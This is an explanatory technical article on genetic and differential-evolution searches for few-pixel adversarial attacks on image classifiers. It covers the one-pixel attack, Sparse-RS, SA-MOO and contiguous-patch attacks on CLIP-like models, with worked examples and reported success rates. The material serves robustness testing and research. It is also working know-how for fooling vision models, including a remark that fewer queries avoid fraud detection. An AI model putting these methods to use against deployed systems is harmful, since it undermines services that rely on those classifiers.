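# Genetic algorithms for few-pixel adversarial attacks on image classifiers

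## Few-pixel attacks and evolutionary search: the basic ideas

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered on purpose to make a classifier give it the wrong label. Most methods for making such images change every pixel slightly. In a few-pixel attack, also called a sparse attack, the attacker may change only a handful of pixels but can give each of them any colour. The attacker has to search for which pixels to change and which colours to give them, and a genetic algorithm is one way to do this. It works with several candidate alterations at once, keeps the better ones, and produces new candidates by combining those and changing them at random.

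### Images, scores and distances

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each consists of 3,072 numbers. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point. If each number is scaled to run from 0 to 1, all possible images fill a box in the space of such points.

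A classifier is a function f that takes such a point and returns a score for every class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted label changes. For an altered image x′ whose true class is y, the margin is

m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max f_j(x′), with the maximum over all classes j other than y.

If a picture of a cat scores 4.1 for cat and 3.0 for dog, with every other class lower, its margin is 1.1. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so it succeeds when the margin falls below zero. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, so the attacker has to raise that class's score above all the others. If the target is truck, the attack fails when the classifier labels the cat a dog.

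Researchers measure the size of an alteration in three ways. The ℓ0 size is the number of changed pixels; Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a colour pixel once however many of its three values change. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. With values scaled from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white in a CIFAR-10 picture gives an ℓ0 size of 1, an ℓ2 size of √3 (about 1.73) and an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8 of the 255 brightness steps gives an ℓ0 size of 1,024, an ℓ2 size of about 1.74 and an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03. The two alterations have almost the same ℓ2 size, though the first leaves an obvious white dot and the second leaves the picture looking unchanged.

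A dense attack may change every pixel, as in the brightness example. A few-pixel attack has a pixel budget, k, which is the largest number of pixels it may change. The set of pixels that an alteration does change is called its support.

Attackers also differ in what they can observe. An attacker with full access to the network can compute gradients, the slopes of the scores with respect to each input value. Under score-based access, the attacker submits an image and sees the class scores. Under decision-based access, the attacker sees only the predicted label, which reveals the sign of the margin but not its size. Each run of the model on one candidate image is a query, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured in queries. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, say that using fewer queries helps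 attackers, because an online service may treat a long run of near-identical images as fraud, and helps developers evaluate models and defences faster.

### Who runs few-pixel attacks

Papers on few-pixel attacks often begin with examples of accidental changes to an image. Croce and Hein liken the changed pixels to pixel failures, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windscreen. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, imagine raindrops that reflect the sun on a stop sign. These accidents resemble attacks only loosely, because raindrops and stickers cover neighbouring pixels and nobody places them by consulting class scores, whereas an attacker can scatter k pixels anywhere and tune each one to the classifier. A successful attack proves that a harmful arrangement of pixels exists, but not how often one would occur by chance.

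Few-pixel attacks are more commonly used to test classifiers. The two usual measures are attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels, and robust accuracy, the share of all test images that it still labels correctly under attack. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack on those 90 makes it mislabel 81, the success rate is 90% and the robust accuracy is 9%.

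The current standard test for few-pixel robustness is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs two gradient-based attacks and one random search and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. Using this test, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured the robust accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network as 5.7% at a budget of five pixels and 0.1% at ten. An ordinarily trained network for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, had a robust accuracy of 2.6% when the attacks could change 50 of each image's 50,176 pixels. A CIFAR-10 network whose training included few-pixel attacks had a robust accuracy of 61.3% at a budget of 20 pixels.

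Such figures are upper bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no harmful set of pixels exists, and a better search can lower the number. For that last network, the new attack in the same paper lowered robust accuracy to 58.0%. Counting every image that either the standard test or the new attack broke lowered it to 56.3%.

A third group uses the attacks to probe models. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) describe few-pixel changes as a way to cut the input space along very low-dimensional slices. Changing one pixel of a greyscale image moves the image along a line parallel to one axis, and changing two moves it within a plane. The points where the label flips along these slices are evidence about the shape of the decision boundary.

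### Why the search is hard

There are about 9.3 × 10¹² ways to choose five of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, before any colour is set. Croce and Hein restrict each chosen pixel to the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each fully off or fully on. That still leaves 8⁵ = 32,768 colourings for each set of five, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ combinations in total. At a million queries a second, trying them all would take more than 9,000 years. For 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the number of possible sets of pixels alone exceeds 10¹⁷⁰.

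Trying one pixel in eight colours takes only 8,192 queries, so an exhaustive search is practical. Two pixels take about 34 million, because every combination has to be tried. Adding the best single pixel, then the next best, and so on would take far fewer queries, but it is unreliable because the best pair may not contain the best single pixel. Croce and Hein warn that a poor choice in the first steps weakens all the later ones that build on it.

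Modas and colleagues, and later Vo and colleagues, describe minimising the number of changed pixels as NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every instance of the problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an attack on a particular photograph may still succeed with the first pixel tried. In practice, it mainly serves to justify the use of heuristics, methods that often find a good answer but do not guarantee one.

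Dense attacks avoid most of this difficulty by following the gradient. The gradient is less useful for a few-pixel attack, even with full access to the network. It describes the effect of a very small change to a pixel value, and dense attacks take steps small enough for it to stay roughly accurate. A few-pixel attack may move a value across its whole range, and the gradient can be quite different by the end. The ℓ0 size has no useful gradient either, because it increases by one as soon as a pixel changes at all and then stays the same however far the pixel moves.

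### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary search needs only a way to compare candidates. It begins with a population, a set of candidate alterations that is usually random. Each candidate gets a fitness, a number used to judge it. An untargeted attack with score-based access can use the margin as the fitness, with lower values being better. Selection decides which candidates survive or become parents. Crossover, or recombination, builds a new candidate from parts of two or more existing ones, while mutation changes one candidate at random. Evaluating the fitness of each new candidate takes one query. This cycle, called a generation, repeats until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

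A toy example uses a three-by-three image whose pixels, numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, are all mid-grey. There are two classes, and the margin starts at 1.0. The attacker may turn two pixels black or white. Turning a pixel white changes the margin by the amount below, and turning it black changes the margin by the same amount in the opposite direction.

```
−0.1   +0.3   −0.2
 0.0   −0.6   +0.1
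+0.5   −0.3   +0.2
```

The attacker cannot see these numbers, only the margin that each query returns. There are 36 pairs of pixels with four colourings each, which makes 144 candidates. The only one that works sets pixel 5 to white and pixel 7 to black, giving a margin of 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1.

Suppose the population has four members, A to D. Selection picks the two with the lowest margins, A and B, as parents. Crossover gives each child one changed pixel from each parent. Mutation then drops one pixel from the support and adds another, so the count stays at two.

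| Candidate | Origin | Changed pixels | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | 1 white, 5 white | 0.3 |
| B | random | 4 white, 7 black | 0.5 |
| C | random | 2 white, 3 white | 1.1 |
| D | random | 6 white, 9 white | 1.3 |
| E | 5 from A and 4 from B; mutation swaps 4 for 8 | 5 white, 8 white | 0.1 |
| F | 1 from A and 7 from B; mutation swaps 1 for 3 | 3 black, 7 black | 0.7 |

The search drops C and D and starts the next generation from the best four candidates, E, A, B and F. It has used six queries and has not yet succeeded. If it now crosses E with B, again taking one pixel from each at random, the child has a one-in-four chance of getting pixel 5 white and pixel 7 black. The attack then succeeds, provided that mutation doesn't change the child.

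The toy example favors crossover because the effects of its pixels add up. Pixel effects need not add up in real networks, although for small changes the assumption is better than it looks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the effect of a swap on the margin with the sum of the separate effects of its dropped and added pixel, and found correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. That result covers swaps of one pixel for another and may not extend to splicing together halves of two large supports, which is a much bigger change.

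### Three searches with loosely used names

The loop above is a standard genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidates, combines parents through crossover, applies mutation, and selects among the results. Each candidate is typically a list of discrete choices, such as which pixels to change.

Differential evolution, which Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price introduced in 1995, also keeps a population, but it treats candidates as lists of real numbers and makes new ones by arithmetic. It takes three existing candidates a, b and c and forms a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed factor such as 0.5. In the standard version, a crossover step then mixes some coordinates of the result with those of an existing candidate, the parent, to produce a child. The algorithm compares the child only with that parent and replaces the parent if the child is at least as good. Poor candidates can therefore survive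 alongside better ones, which helps keep the population varied.

Single-candidate random search has no population. It holds one alteration, proposes a random change to it, and keeps the change only if the result is better, which is called greedy acceptance. Sparse-RS, the version used in sparse-AutoAttack, swaps some randomly chosen pixels, gives each new pixel a random extreme colour, and undoes the move unless the loss (the margin, or a related measure of error) goes down. Crossover is impossible because there is no second candidate. In the toy example, a search holding candidate A would have one chance in 28 of finding the winning swap on each query, because it must drop pixel 1 and not pixel 5, pick pixel 7 out of seven, and colour it black. Crossover between E and B has better odds only because earlier queries were used to find and keep B.

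Specialists in evolutionary computation would count the single-candidate search as evolutionary too, with one parent and one child per generation, and papers do not use the labels consistently. Su and colleagues use differential evolution without its crossover step. SparseEvo, by Vo and colleagues, has a step named "binary differential recombination", but its candidates are strings of zeros and ones that mark which pixels to change, and its loop of recombination, mutation and replacement of the worst member is closer to a genetic algorithm than to differential evolution. It is therefore safer to classify a method by its operators than by its name. An attacker who can only send queries can also use methods that are not evolutionary. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists reinforcement learning, the rearrangement of existing pixels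 and Bayesian search among the later methods.

### From every pixel to a few dozen

Christian Szegedy and colleagues brought adversarial images for deep networks to wide attention with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They suggested, as a possible explanation, that such images are extremely improbable yet lie close to virtually every test image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed adversarial images to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. They used this explanation to derive a fast attack that shifts every input value slightly in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. Both papers studied dense changes, which are spread across many pixels.

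In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) described an attack that changes a small fraction of an image's pixels. The attack needs full access to the network. It uses the derivatives of the class scores to compute a saliency map, which ranks pixels by how much brightening them would raise the target class's score and lower the others. It sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, recomputes the map and repeats. It works on pairs because very few single pixels both raise the target score and lower the rest, while one pixel in a pair can make up for a small flaw in the other. On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, targeted attacks succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

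In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (December 2016), Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attacked image classifiers without using gradients. They first changed single pixels at random in CIFAR-10 images, which often changed the predicted label. At their strongest setting, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels were each enough to change the label, but that setting gave pixels values that no valid image can contain, so the figure is little evidence of how well the attack works on real images. Their main method, a greedy local search, keeps the final image within the valid range. It tests a random tenth of the pixels, alters the five that most reduce the probability of the true class, and then looks for the next five in small squares around those. The search raised one CIFAR-10 network's error rate from 11.65% to 97.63%, changing an average of 3.75% of the pixels (about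 38 of 1,024) in the images it successfully attacked.

On ImageNet, about 23% of the pixels this search chose were in the top tenth of a gradient-based saliency map, compared with 10% for random choice, so queries alone had recovered part of the information in the gradient. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan proposed their attacks as a "litmus test" for robust networks and treated changing a single pixel as a first experiment before modifying larger sets. In 2017, Su and colleagues limited the whole attack to one pixel and used differential evolution to find it.

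## The one-pixel attack and differential evolution

Su and colleagues describe each changed pixel with five numbers: its x and y coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. A candidate lists these numbers for every changed pixel, so it has five numbers in a one-pixel attack and 25 in a five-pixel attack.

### The search step by step

The search begins with 400 random candidates. For a CIFAR-10 image, both pixel coordinates are drawn from a uniform distribution over 1 to 32, and each colour value is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127. About a third of the colour draws fall outside the valid range of 0 to 255. If the program clips these to the nearest valid value, roughly two thirds of the candidates start with at least one colour value at 0 or 255.

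In each generation, differential evolution produces 400 children, one for each member of the population. Each child is a + F(b − c), where a, b and c are three different candidates picked at random, and Su and colleagues set the scale factor F to 0.5. One version of their paper mistakenly prints a plus sign inside the bracket. A later version has the minus sign, as does the same group's follow-up, *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019). With a plus sign, the search would hardly work. If the population were spread evenly over positions 1 to 32, its children would have an average position of 33, which is outside the image.

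The following numbers produce one child:

```
              x     y     R     G     B
a            10    20   200    40    90
b            14     8   250   100    30
c             6    12    50   180    10
b − c         8    −4   200   −80    20
a + 0.5(b−c) 14    18   300     0   100
```

The red value of 300 is above the maximum, so it becomes 255. The child changes the pixel at position (14, 18) to a strong pinkish red, and the attacker runs the classifier once on the resulting image. If this is child number 37, it competes with candidate number 37 for place 37 in the population. The formula did not use candidate 37, and there is no crossover to mix the two, so the child inherits no values from this "parent".

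The step size adjusts itself. Early on, the candidates are scattered over the image, so b − c is usually large. Once many of them have gathered around the same few pixels, the differences shrink and the search makes finer changes.

The fitness is the network's probability for the target class on CIFAR-10, which the search maximizes, and for the true class on ImageNet, which it minimizes. The search runs for at most 100 generations, which takes 40,000 queries to evaluate the children. It stops early if the target's probability passes a threshold (50% in one version of the paper, 90% in the later one) or, on ImageNet, if the true class's probability drops below 5%.

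### Success rates

Su and colleagues attacked 500 images on each of three CIFAR-10 networks. They ran nine targeted attacks on every image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any of the nine worked. Targeted attacks succeeded 17% to 23% of the time, or for about two of the nine wrong classes per image on average. The untargeted rates, in the second column of the table, were much higher.

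| Network | Kaggle CIFAR-10 | Original CIFAR-10 | Random search (Kaggle) | Average queries per adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71% | 22.60% | 49.70% | 16,000 |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% | 41.72% | 12,400 |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% | 15.57% | 20,000 |

The first set of figures, which made the attack famous, comes from an unusual CIFAR-10 test set of 300,000 pictures distributed by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Su and colleagues found that many of the pictures were blurred, rotated or clipped, or already contained a few random bad pixels. They suggest that the networks are less accurate and less confident on such pictures, which makes the attack easier.

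On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, but on the Kaggle set they attacked all images and treated the network's predicted label as the true one. An attack on a misclassified image therefore still had to change the network's prediction, though the network was probably unsure about many of these images.

This second difference can explain only part of the gap. The networks' reported error rates were 12% to 15%. If the attack had succeeded on every misclassified Kaggle image and otherwise done as well as on the original set, the three success rates would have been about 33%, 43% and 41%, far below the reported ones. The noise in the images probably accounts for much of the rest, though Su and colleagues also altered two of the networks slightly between the experiments. The method of counting successes made little difference. On the original set,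 nine targeted attacks per image gave untargeted success rates of 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to the results of a direct untargeted attack in the table.

The original-set figures are better for comparison with other attacks, which usually start from correctly classified images. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up with the same search settings, also counts an attack as successful only if the image was correctly classified before the attack.

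The reported results also changed between versions of the paper. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), an early survey, quotes a success rate of 70.97% over three networks, with an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong label. Later versions of the paper give average success rates of 68.36% and then 67.97%, with confidences of about 73% and 74%. The success rate fell only slightly, but the lower confidences no longer support the claim that a single pixel makes networks almost certain of a wrong answer.

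With larger budgets, the untargeted success rate on Kaggle images was 86.53% for three pixels and 86.34% for five. These rates may come from different networks, so they are not evidence that the last two pixels add nothing. According to the caption of the results table, the three-pixel attack was on the All Convolutional Network and the five-pixel attack was on Network in Network, but the text of the paper assigns both to the All Convolutional Network. If the caption is right, three pixels raised the rate on the first network from 68.71% to 86.53% and five raised it on the second from 72.85% to 86.34%, so the two budgets cannot be compared.

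On ImageNet, Su and colleagues tested one network, AlexNet, and succeeded on 16.04% of the images. One version of the paper reports 150 images and another 105, so sampling error alone is about six or seven percentage points either way. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) repeated the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a standard implementation of differential evolution and the same limit of 40,000 queries, and found a similar success rate of 15.4%. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the rate was 11.1% on VGG-16 and 7.1% on Inception V3.

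Even a single changed pixel is also often plainly visible in a 32 by 32 picture, because the colour change is large. The one-pixel attacks by Su and colleagues moved each colour value by an average of 123 to 158 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### What the search costs and what it adds

On CIFAR-10, the attack uses 12,400 to 20,000 queries on average, more than the 8,192 needed to try all eight extreme colours at every pixel. This exhaustive search would miss pixels that work only in an intermediate colour, but one pass would test all nine target classes. Differential evolution needs a separate run for each class, and nine runs can take up to 360,000 queries.

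Differential evolution compares better with exhaustive search on larger images. *Consensus-based optimization* calculates that the same exhaustive search on a 224 by 224 image takes 8 × 224², or about 401,000 queries, and recommends that an attacker who can make more queries than this try everything. Su and colleagues needed 25,600 queries on average for AlexNet. In the 2025 repetition, successful attacks on the same network needed only 3,871 on average, and half of them needed fewer than 800. Part of the difference probably comes from the stopping rule, because the original search kept running until the probability of the true class fell below 5%, even if the label had already changed.

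Su and colleagues also compared their attack with random search to find out whether evolution helps. Choosing a pixel and a colour at random succeeded on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of the Kaggle images. Differential evolution's success rates were 19 to 48 percentage points higher, with the largest difference on VGG16.

However, the size of the two budgets is unclear. The paper describes 100 random tries per image, but then gives 80,000 evaluations for both methods. Neither number matches the 400 × 100 = 40,000 children that differential evolution can produce in one run. The 80,000 may come from counting parents and children together, but a parent's score is already known and requires no new query. Moreover, the comparison uses the success rates for differential evolution that combine nine targeted searches per image.

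If random search really had only 100 tries, its results are impressive and the comparison is unfair. If, for example, one random change in 200 works on a certain image, 100 tries would have a 39% chance of finding one, and 1,000 tries would have a 99% chance. A random search with 40,000 tries might have closed much of the gap. It might not have done so on VGG16, where successful changes seem to be rarer, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

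The 2025 repetition offers a cleaner comparison, though with other optimisers instead of pure random search. On AlexNet, consensus-based optimisation, in which a group of candidates drifts towards a weighted average that favours its best members, reached 15.0%, almost the same as differential evolution. Natural evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from random samples around a single point, reached only 1.7%. A single-candidate search that occasionally makes very long jumps reached 5.9%. Half of its successes came within 18 queries, which suggests that it found the easy images and got stuck on the others. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* attributes the difficulty of the one-pixel problem to a landscape with little structure. In such a landscape, spreading many candidates across the image seems to matter more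 than the formula used to move them.

### Tuning differential evolution

The one-pixel attack used the simplest form of differential evolution, which later work tried to improve. In their five-pixel study, Su and colleagues changed the fitness function to also reward faint alterations. The new function, which the search minimises, weights the probability of the true class by 0.25 and the size of the colour change by 0.75. They then varied the scale factor and added two kinds of crossover, one that copies pixel positions from parent to child and one that copies colours.

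Changing the scale factor and crossover settings had little effect on the success rate. On the All Convolutional Network, scale factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gave success rates of 70.63%, 71.46% and 72.00%, and the nine combinations of crossover settings gave rates between 70.86% and 72.29%. With 500 images, the sampling error is about four percentage points in either direction, so the experiment found no difference between the variants. Su and colleagues conclude that crossover of this kind does not help, and suggest that a pixel's position and colour are effective only in combination.

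The scale factor affected how visible the changes were. The average change was 20.3 brightness steps per colour value with a factor of 0.1, and 25.7 with a factor of 0.9. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerable pixels lie in groups, so that a short step from a good candidate often leads to another good one. The five-pixel attack mainly spreads the change over more pixels. Its five pixels each move by about 20 steps, roughly 100 in total, while the single pixel in the earlier attack on the same network moved by 123.

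Making the perturbations less visible took many queries. All variants used their 40,000 evaluations on average, because the search continued until the combined fitness fell below a very low threshold. On AlexNet, the five-pixel attack succeeded on 31.87% of 250 images with a scale factor of 0.1 and on 26.69% with a factor of 0.5.

*Image Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Adaptive Parameter Adjustable Differential Evolution* (2023) adjusts the scale factor and crossover probability during the search. They start near 1 and 0.9 respectively, then drift towards values that recently produced improvements, while a further term lowers them as the generations pass. At first, mutation starts from randomly chosen candidates, as in the original attack. Later generations give increasing weight to a second mutation formula that starts from the best candidate found so far. The aim is to explore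 widely at the beginning and refine a good solution at the end.

With 400 candidates and 100 generations, this method succeeded on 40% to 52% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with one pixel, 71% to 77% with three, and 83% to 84% with five. For Network in Network, the one-pixel rate was 44%, compared with 35.20% for the original attack on the original test set. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, the method succeeded on only 4% to 10% of the images with one pixel and 51% to 60% with five.

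The comparison with the original attack has limits. The networks were trained separately, and the method changes the scale factor, the mutation formula and the crossover together, so the gain cannot be traced to any one of them. The samples also seem to have been small. With one exception that looks like a misprint, the targeted success rates are all multiples of 1/90, as they would be if ten images were each tested with nine targets. The new method also did worse than JADE, an older adaptive variant, on a ResNet with three pixels, where the listed success rates are 71% and 77.5%.

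### Scattered pixels and solid shapes

All these attacks can put their pixels anywhere. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) tested whether scattered pixels work better than pixels kept together in a row, a column, a diagonal or a square patch. They attacked two ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50 and VAN) and four models that connect images with text (ALIGN, AltCLIP, CLIP and GroupViT). The image-text models classify a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a goose" and choosing the best fit.

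Scattered pixels are encoded as in the one-pixel attack, with two numbers for each pixel's position and three for its color. A solid shape needs only one position, because the positions of its other pixels follow from it. A 4 by 4 patch therefore takes 2 + 3 × 16 = 50 numbers, while 16 scattered pixels take 5 × 16 = 80.

The search was greedier than the original. It used 300 candidates and 100 generations, always started from the current best candidate, included crossover, and kept the best 300 of the 600 parents and children instead of comparing each child with only one other candidate. The random baselines also tested 30,000 candidates per image, which avoids the confusion over budgets in the earlier comparison.

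Scattered pixels were generally the most effective on five of the six models. In targeted attacks on CLIP, their success rate rose from about 50% with four pixels to 68% with 16, while the patch's rate rose from 33% to 50%. On ALIGN, the patch was more effective. An untargeted 16-pixel patch fooled the model on 99 of 100 images, although it covered less than 0.02% of the picture. Random patches succeeded on 85%, only slightly less often than the evolved scattered pixels, so the shape of the alteration mattered more on this model than the evolutionary search.

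Botocan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models process images. CLIP, AltCLIP and GroupViT use vision transformers, which cut a picture into square tiles and process each tile as a unit, so scattered pixels can disturb more tiles. ALIGN uses a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, so a compact patch can fill a whole filter. This explanation is plausible but untested, and their own results count against the part about convolutional networks, because ResNet-50 and VAN are also convolutional and scattered pixels worked best on both.

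The result on ALIGN also shows a weakness of the search. A 4 by 4 patch is one possible arrangement of 16 pixels, so the scattered attack could have produced every alteration that the patch attack found. When the patch attack succeeds more often with the same number of queries, the scattered search must have missed alterations that would have worked.

Botocan and colleagues found the four image-text models easier to fool than the two ordinary classifiers, ResNet-50 and VAN. In targeted attacks, no method's success rate exceeded 45% on ResNet-50 or about 25% on VAN. They suggest that training on general image-caption pairs makes models more flexible but less robust. However, the ordinary classifiers were far more accurate, at about 80% compared with 32% to 70%. The image-text models may simply have had smaller margins on these 1,000 classes, even for the pictures they labelled correctly.

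There is little evidence on newer models. The 2025 repetition used three networks from 2012 to 2015. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies published since 2017 and found that most of the field still relies on differential evolution, often on small benchmark images and without agreed measures of success. They name the specific weaknesses of transformers as a priority for future research. The low success rates on ImageNet suggest that one-pixel attacks are a minor threat to classifiers of large images, but those rates all come from the older networks.

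### Why the list encoding scales badly

The list of positions and colours works well for one pixel in a small image. On a CIFAR-10 image, 40,000 queries are enough to test every pixel about 39 times. The AlexNet images have 227 × 227 = 51,529 pixels, so the same budget cannot test each pixel even once. Su and colleagues kept the budget fixed for ImageNet because a proportionally larger search would have taken too long.

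Changing more pixels causes a different problem. Differential evolution works on an ordered list of pixels, but their order has no effect on the picture. Five pixels can be listed in 120 orders and 16 pixels in about 2 × 10¹³. Suppose that candidate b lists a pixel at (5, 5) and then one at (25, 25), and that candidate c lists the same two pixels, with the same colours, in the opposite order. The two pictures are identical, so comparing them gives no useful information. But b − c is (−20, −20) for the first entry and (20, 20) for the second. With a scale factor of 0.5, this moves each of the child's pixels ten places along both axes.

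Arithmetic on positions also assumes that nearby pixels have similar effects. Small scale factors work well, which gives this assumption some support over short distances, but it has little justification over long ones. A pixel halfway between an ear and a paw has no particular connection with either.

Finally, without crossover each child changes the whole list. If four of a candidate's five pixels are well placed and the fifth is useless, the search cannot keep the four and replace only the fifth. It has to shift all five, and the chance that every shift is harmless falls as the pixel budget grows. A mutation that treats the pixels as a set and replaces only some of them at a time avoids both the duplicate orderings and the loss of pixels that already work.

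## Mutation with a fixed number of pixels

Later attacks represent each candidate as a set M of k pixel positions and a new colour for each position, instead of an ordered list of numbers.

The mutation that goes with this encoding is the swap. It picks q of the k changed pixels at random and gives them back their original colours. It then picks q of the N − k untouched pixels and gives each a new colour. If A is the set of dropped pixels and B the set of added ones, the child's support is

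M′ = (M \ A) ∪ B, with |A| = |B| = q.

The remaining k − q pixels keep their positions and colours. Here is a swap with k = 4 and q = 1:

```
parent   (3,17) white   (9,9) red        (20,4) blue   (28,30) black
drop                    (9,9)
add                     (14,22) yellow
child    (3,17) white   (14,22) yellow   (20,4) blue   (28,30) black
```

A single swap is a small change, but with 20 changed pixels in a 32 by 32 image and eight extreme colours to choose from, each candidate has 20 × 1,004 × 8 = 160,640 possible children.

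### Sparse-RS: one candidate and shrinking swaps

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the single-candidate search that sparse-AutoAttack uses, is built entirely on this mutation. It starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours and makes one swap per query, accepting swaps greedily. It minimises the margin for untargeted attacks and the cross-entropy of the target class for targeted attacks.

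The attack always uses its full pixel budget and the most extreme colours, because larger changes should lead to a wrong label sooner. The only setting to tune is α_init, which controls how many pixels each swap replaces. That number is a fraction α of the k pixels, rounded to a whole number and never less than one, and α falls in nine stages from α_init/2 to α_init/20. The table shows the stages for a limit of 10,000 queries and α_init = 0.3, the value that Croce and colleagues used for untargeted attacks. The length of each stage scales in proportion to the query limit.

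| From query | α | Pixels swapped, k = 24 | Pixels swapped, k = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 4 | 22 or 23 |
| 50 | 0.075 | 2 | 11 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 1 | 9 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 1 | 7 or 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0375 | 1 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| 4,000 | 0.025 | 1 | 4 |
| 6,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 0.015 | 1 | 2 |

Croce and colleagues tested the schedule against swaps of constant size on a VGG network for ImageNet. Small constant swaps succeeded about as often as the schedule but needed more queries, especially with larger budgets. Large constant swaps succeeded clearly less often. The exact value of α_init had little effect on success rates, which stayed close to 100% for values from 0.01 to 1, with a slight drop at the top end. Values between 0.1 and 0.4 used the fewest queries.

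The early stages matter most for easy images. With 50 pixels, the attack succeeded on 97.4% of the images, averaged over ten random seeds, and half of the successes took no more than about 80 queries. With 150 pixels, the median was 26 queries, so more than half of the successes came while the search was still replacing over 20 pixels at a time. The long final stages, which make small swaps, are useful for the minority of images that need more queries.

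### SA-MOO: two candidates and a value of zero

Sparse-RS does not search for attacks that change fewer than k pixels. Williams and Li's 2023 paper, *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, presented SA-MOO, an evolutionary attack that searches for a wrong label and also tries to change fewer pixels, keeping the alteration small, in the same run.

It uses the same set of k positions but stores a change for each colour value instead of a new colour. The change is −1, 0 or 1. Image values run from 0 to 1 and the result has to stay in that range, so −1 turns a colour channel fully off, 1 turns it fully on, and 0 leaves it as it was. Each channel of a new pixel gets a 0 with probability 0.3. The search then runs as follows:

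1. Create two candidates, each with k random positions and random changes.
2. Cross the two to make two children. A parameter p_c limits how many pixels they exchange.
3. Mutate each child with a swap that replaces a fraction p_m of its k pixels.
4. Run the classifier on both children, which takes two queries.
5. Rank the two parents and two children together, keep the best two, and return to step 2.

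A candidate that fools the classifier ranks above one that does not. If both fool it, the one with the smaller ℓ2 size ranks higher. If neither does, the one with the lower loss ranks higher.

Williams and Li present SA-MOO as multi-objective optimisation, which normally keeps a range of trade-offs between competing goals. But their rules rank almost any two candidates in a definite order, so there are no trade-offs to keep. Until the first successful attack, SA-MOO minimises the loss and ignores the size of the perturbation. After that, it minimises the size and accepts only children that the classifier still mislabels.

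The pixel count can fall because 0 is one of the allowed values. When all changes are −1, 0 or 1, the square of the ℓ2 size equals the number of non-zero changes. A candidate with 24 pixels has 72 channels, about 50 of them non-zero at the start, so its ℓ2 size is about 7.1. After the first success, replacing a pixel that has three non-zero changes with one that has a single non-zero change lowers the squared size by two, and the search keeps the swap if the classifier still gives the wrong label. Sometimes all three changes for a new pixel are 0. That pixel counts towards the k pixels in the set but leaves the picture unchanged there, so the attack alters one pixel fewer. Without the value 0, every candidate would have the same ℓ2 size and the second rule would have no effect.

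A new pixel has only a 0.3³ = 2.7% chance of drawing three zeros and being blank, so a random candidate with 24 places begins with 23.4 changed pixels on average. Williams and Li ran the search for its full budget of 1,000 queries on every CIFAR-10 image, even after it had succeeded. On one network, untargeted attacks ended with 15.0 changed pixels on average and targeted attacks with 18.4. Targeted attacks are harder, so they probably had fewer queries left to reduce the number of changed pixels.

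### How large the mutation should be

Williams and Li chose p_m and p_c by testing all 25 combinations of the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They ran each combination on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with both targeted and untargeted attacks, against an adversarially trained network (one whose training included adversarial images). They ran the full set of tests twice, once with a fixed p_m and once with p_m as the starting value of the Sparse-RS schedule.

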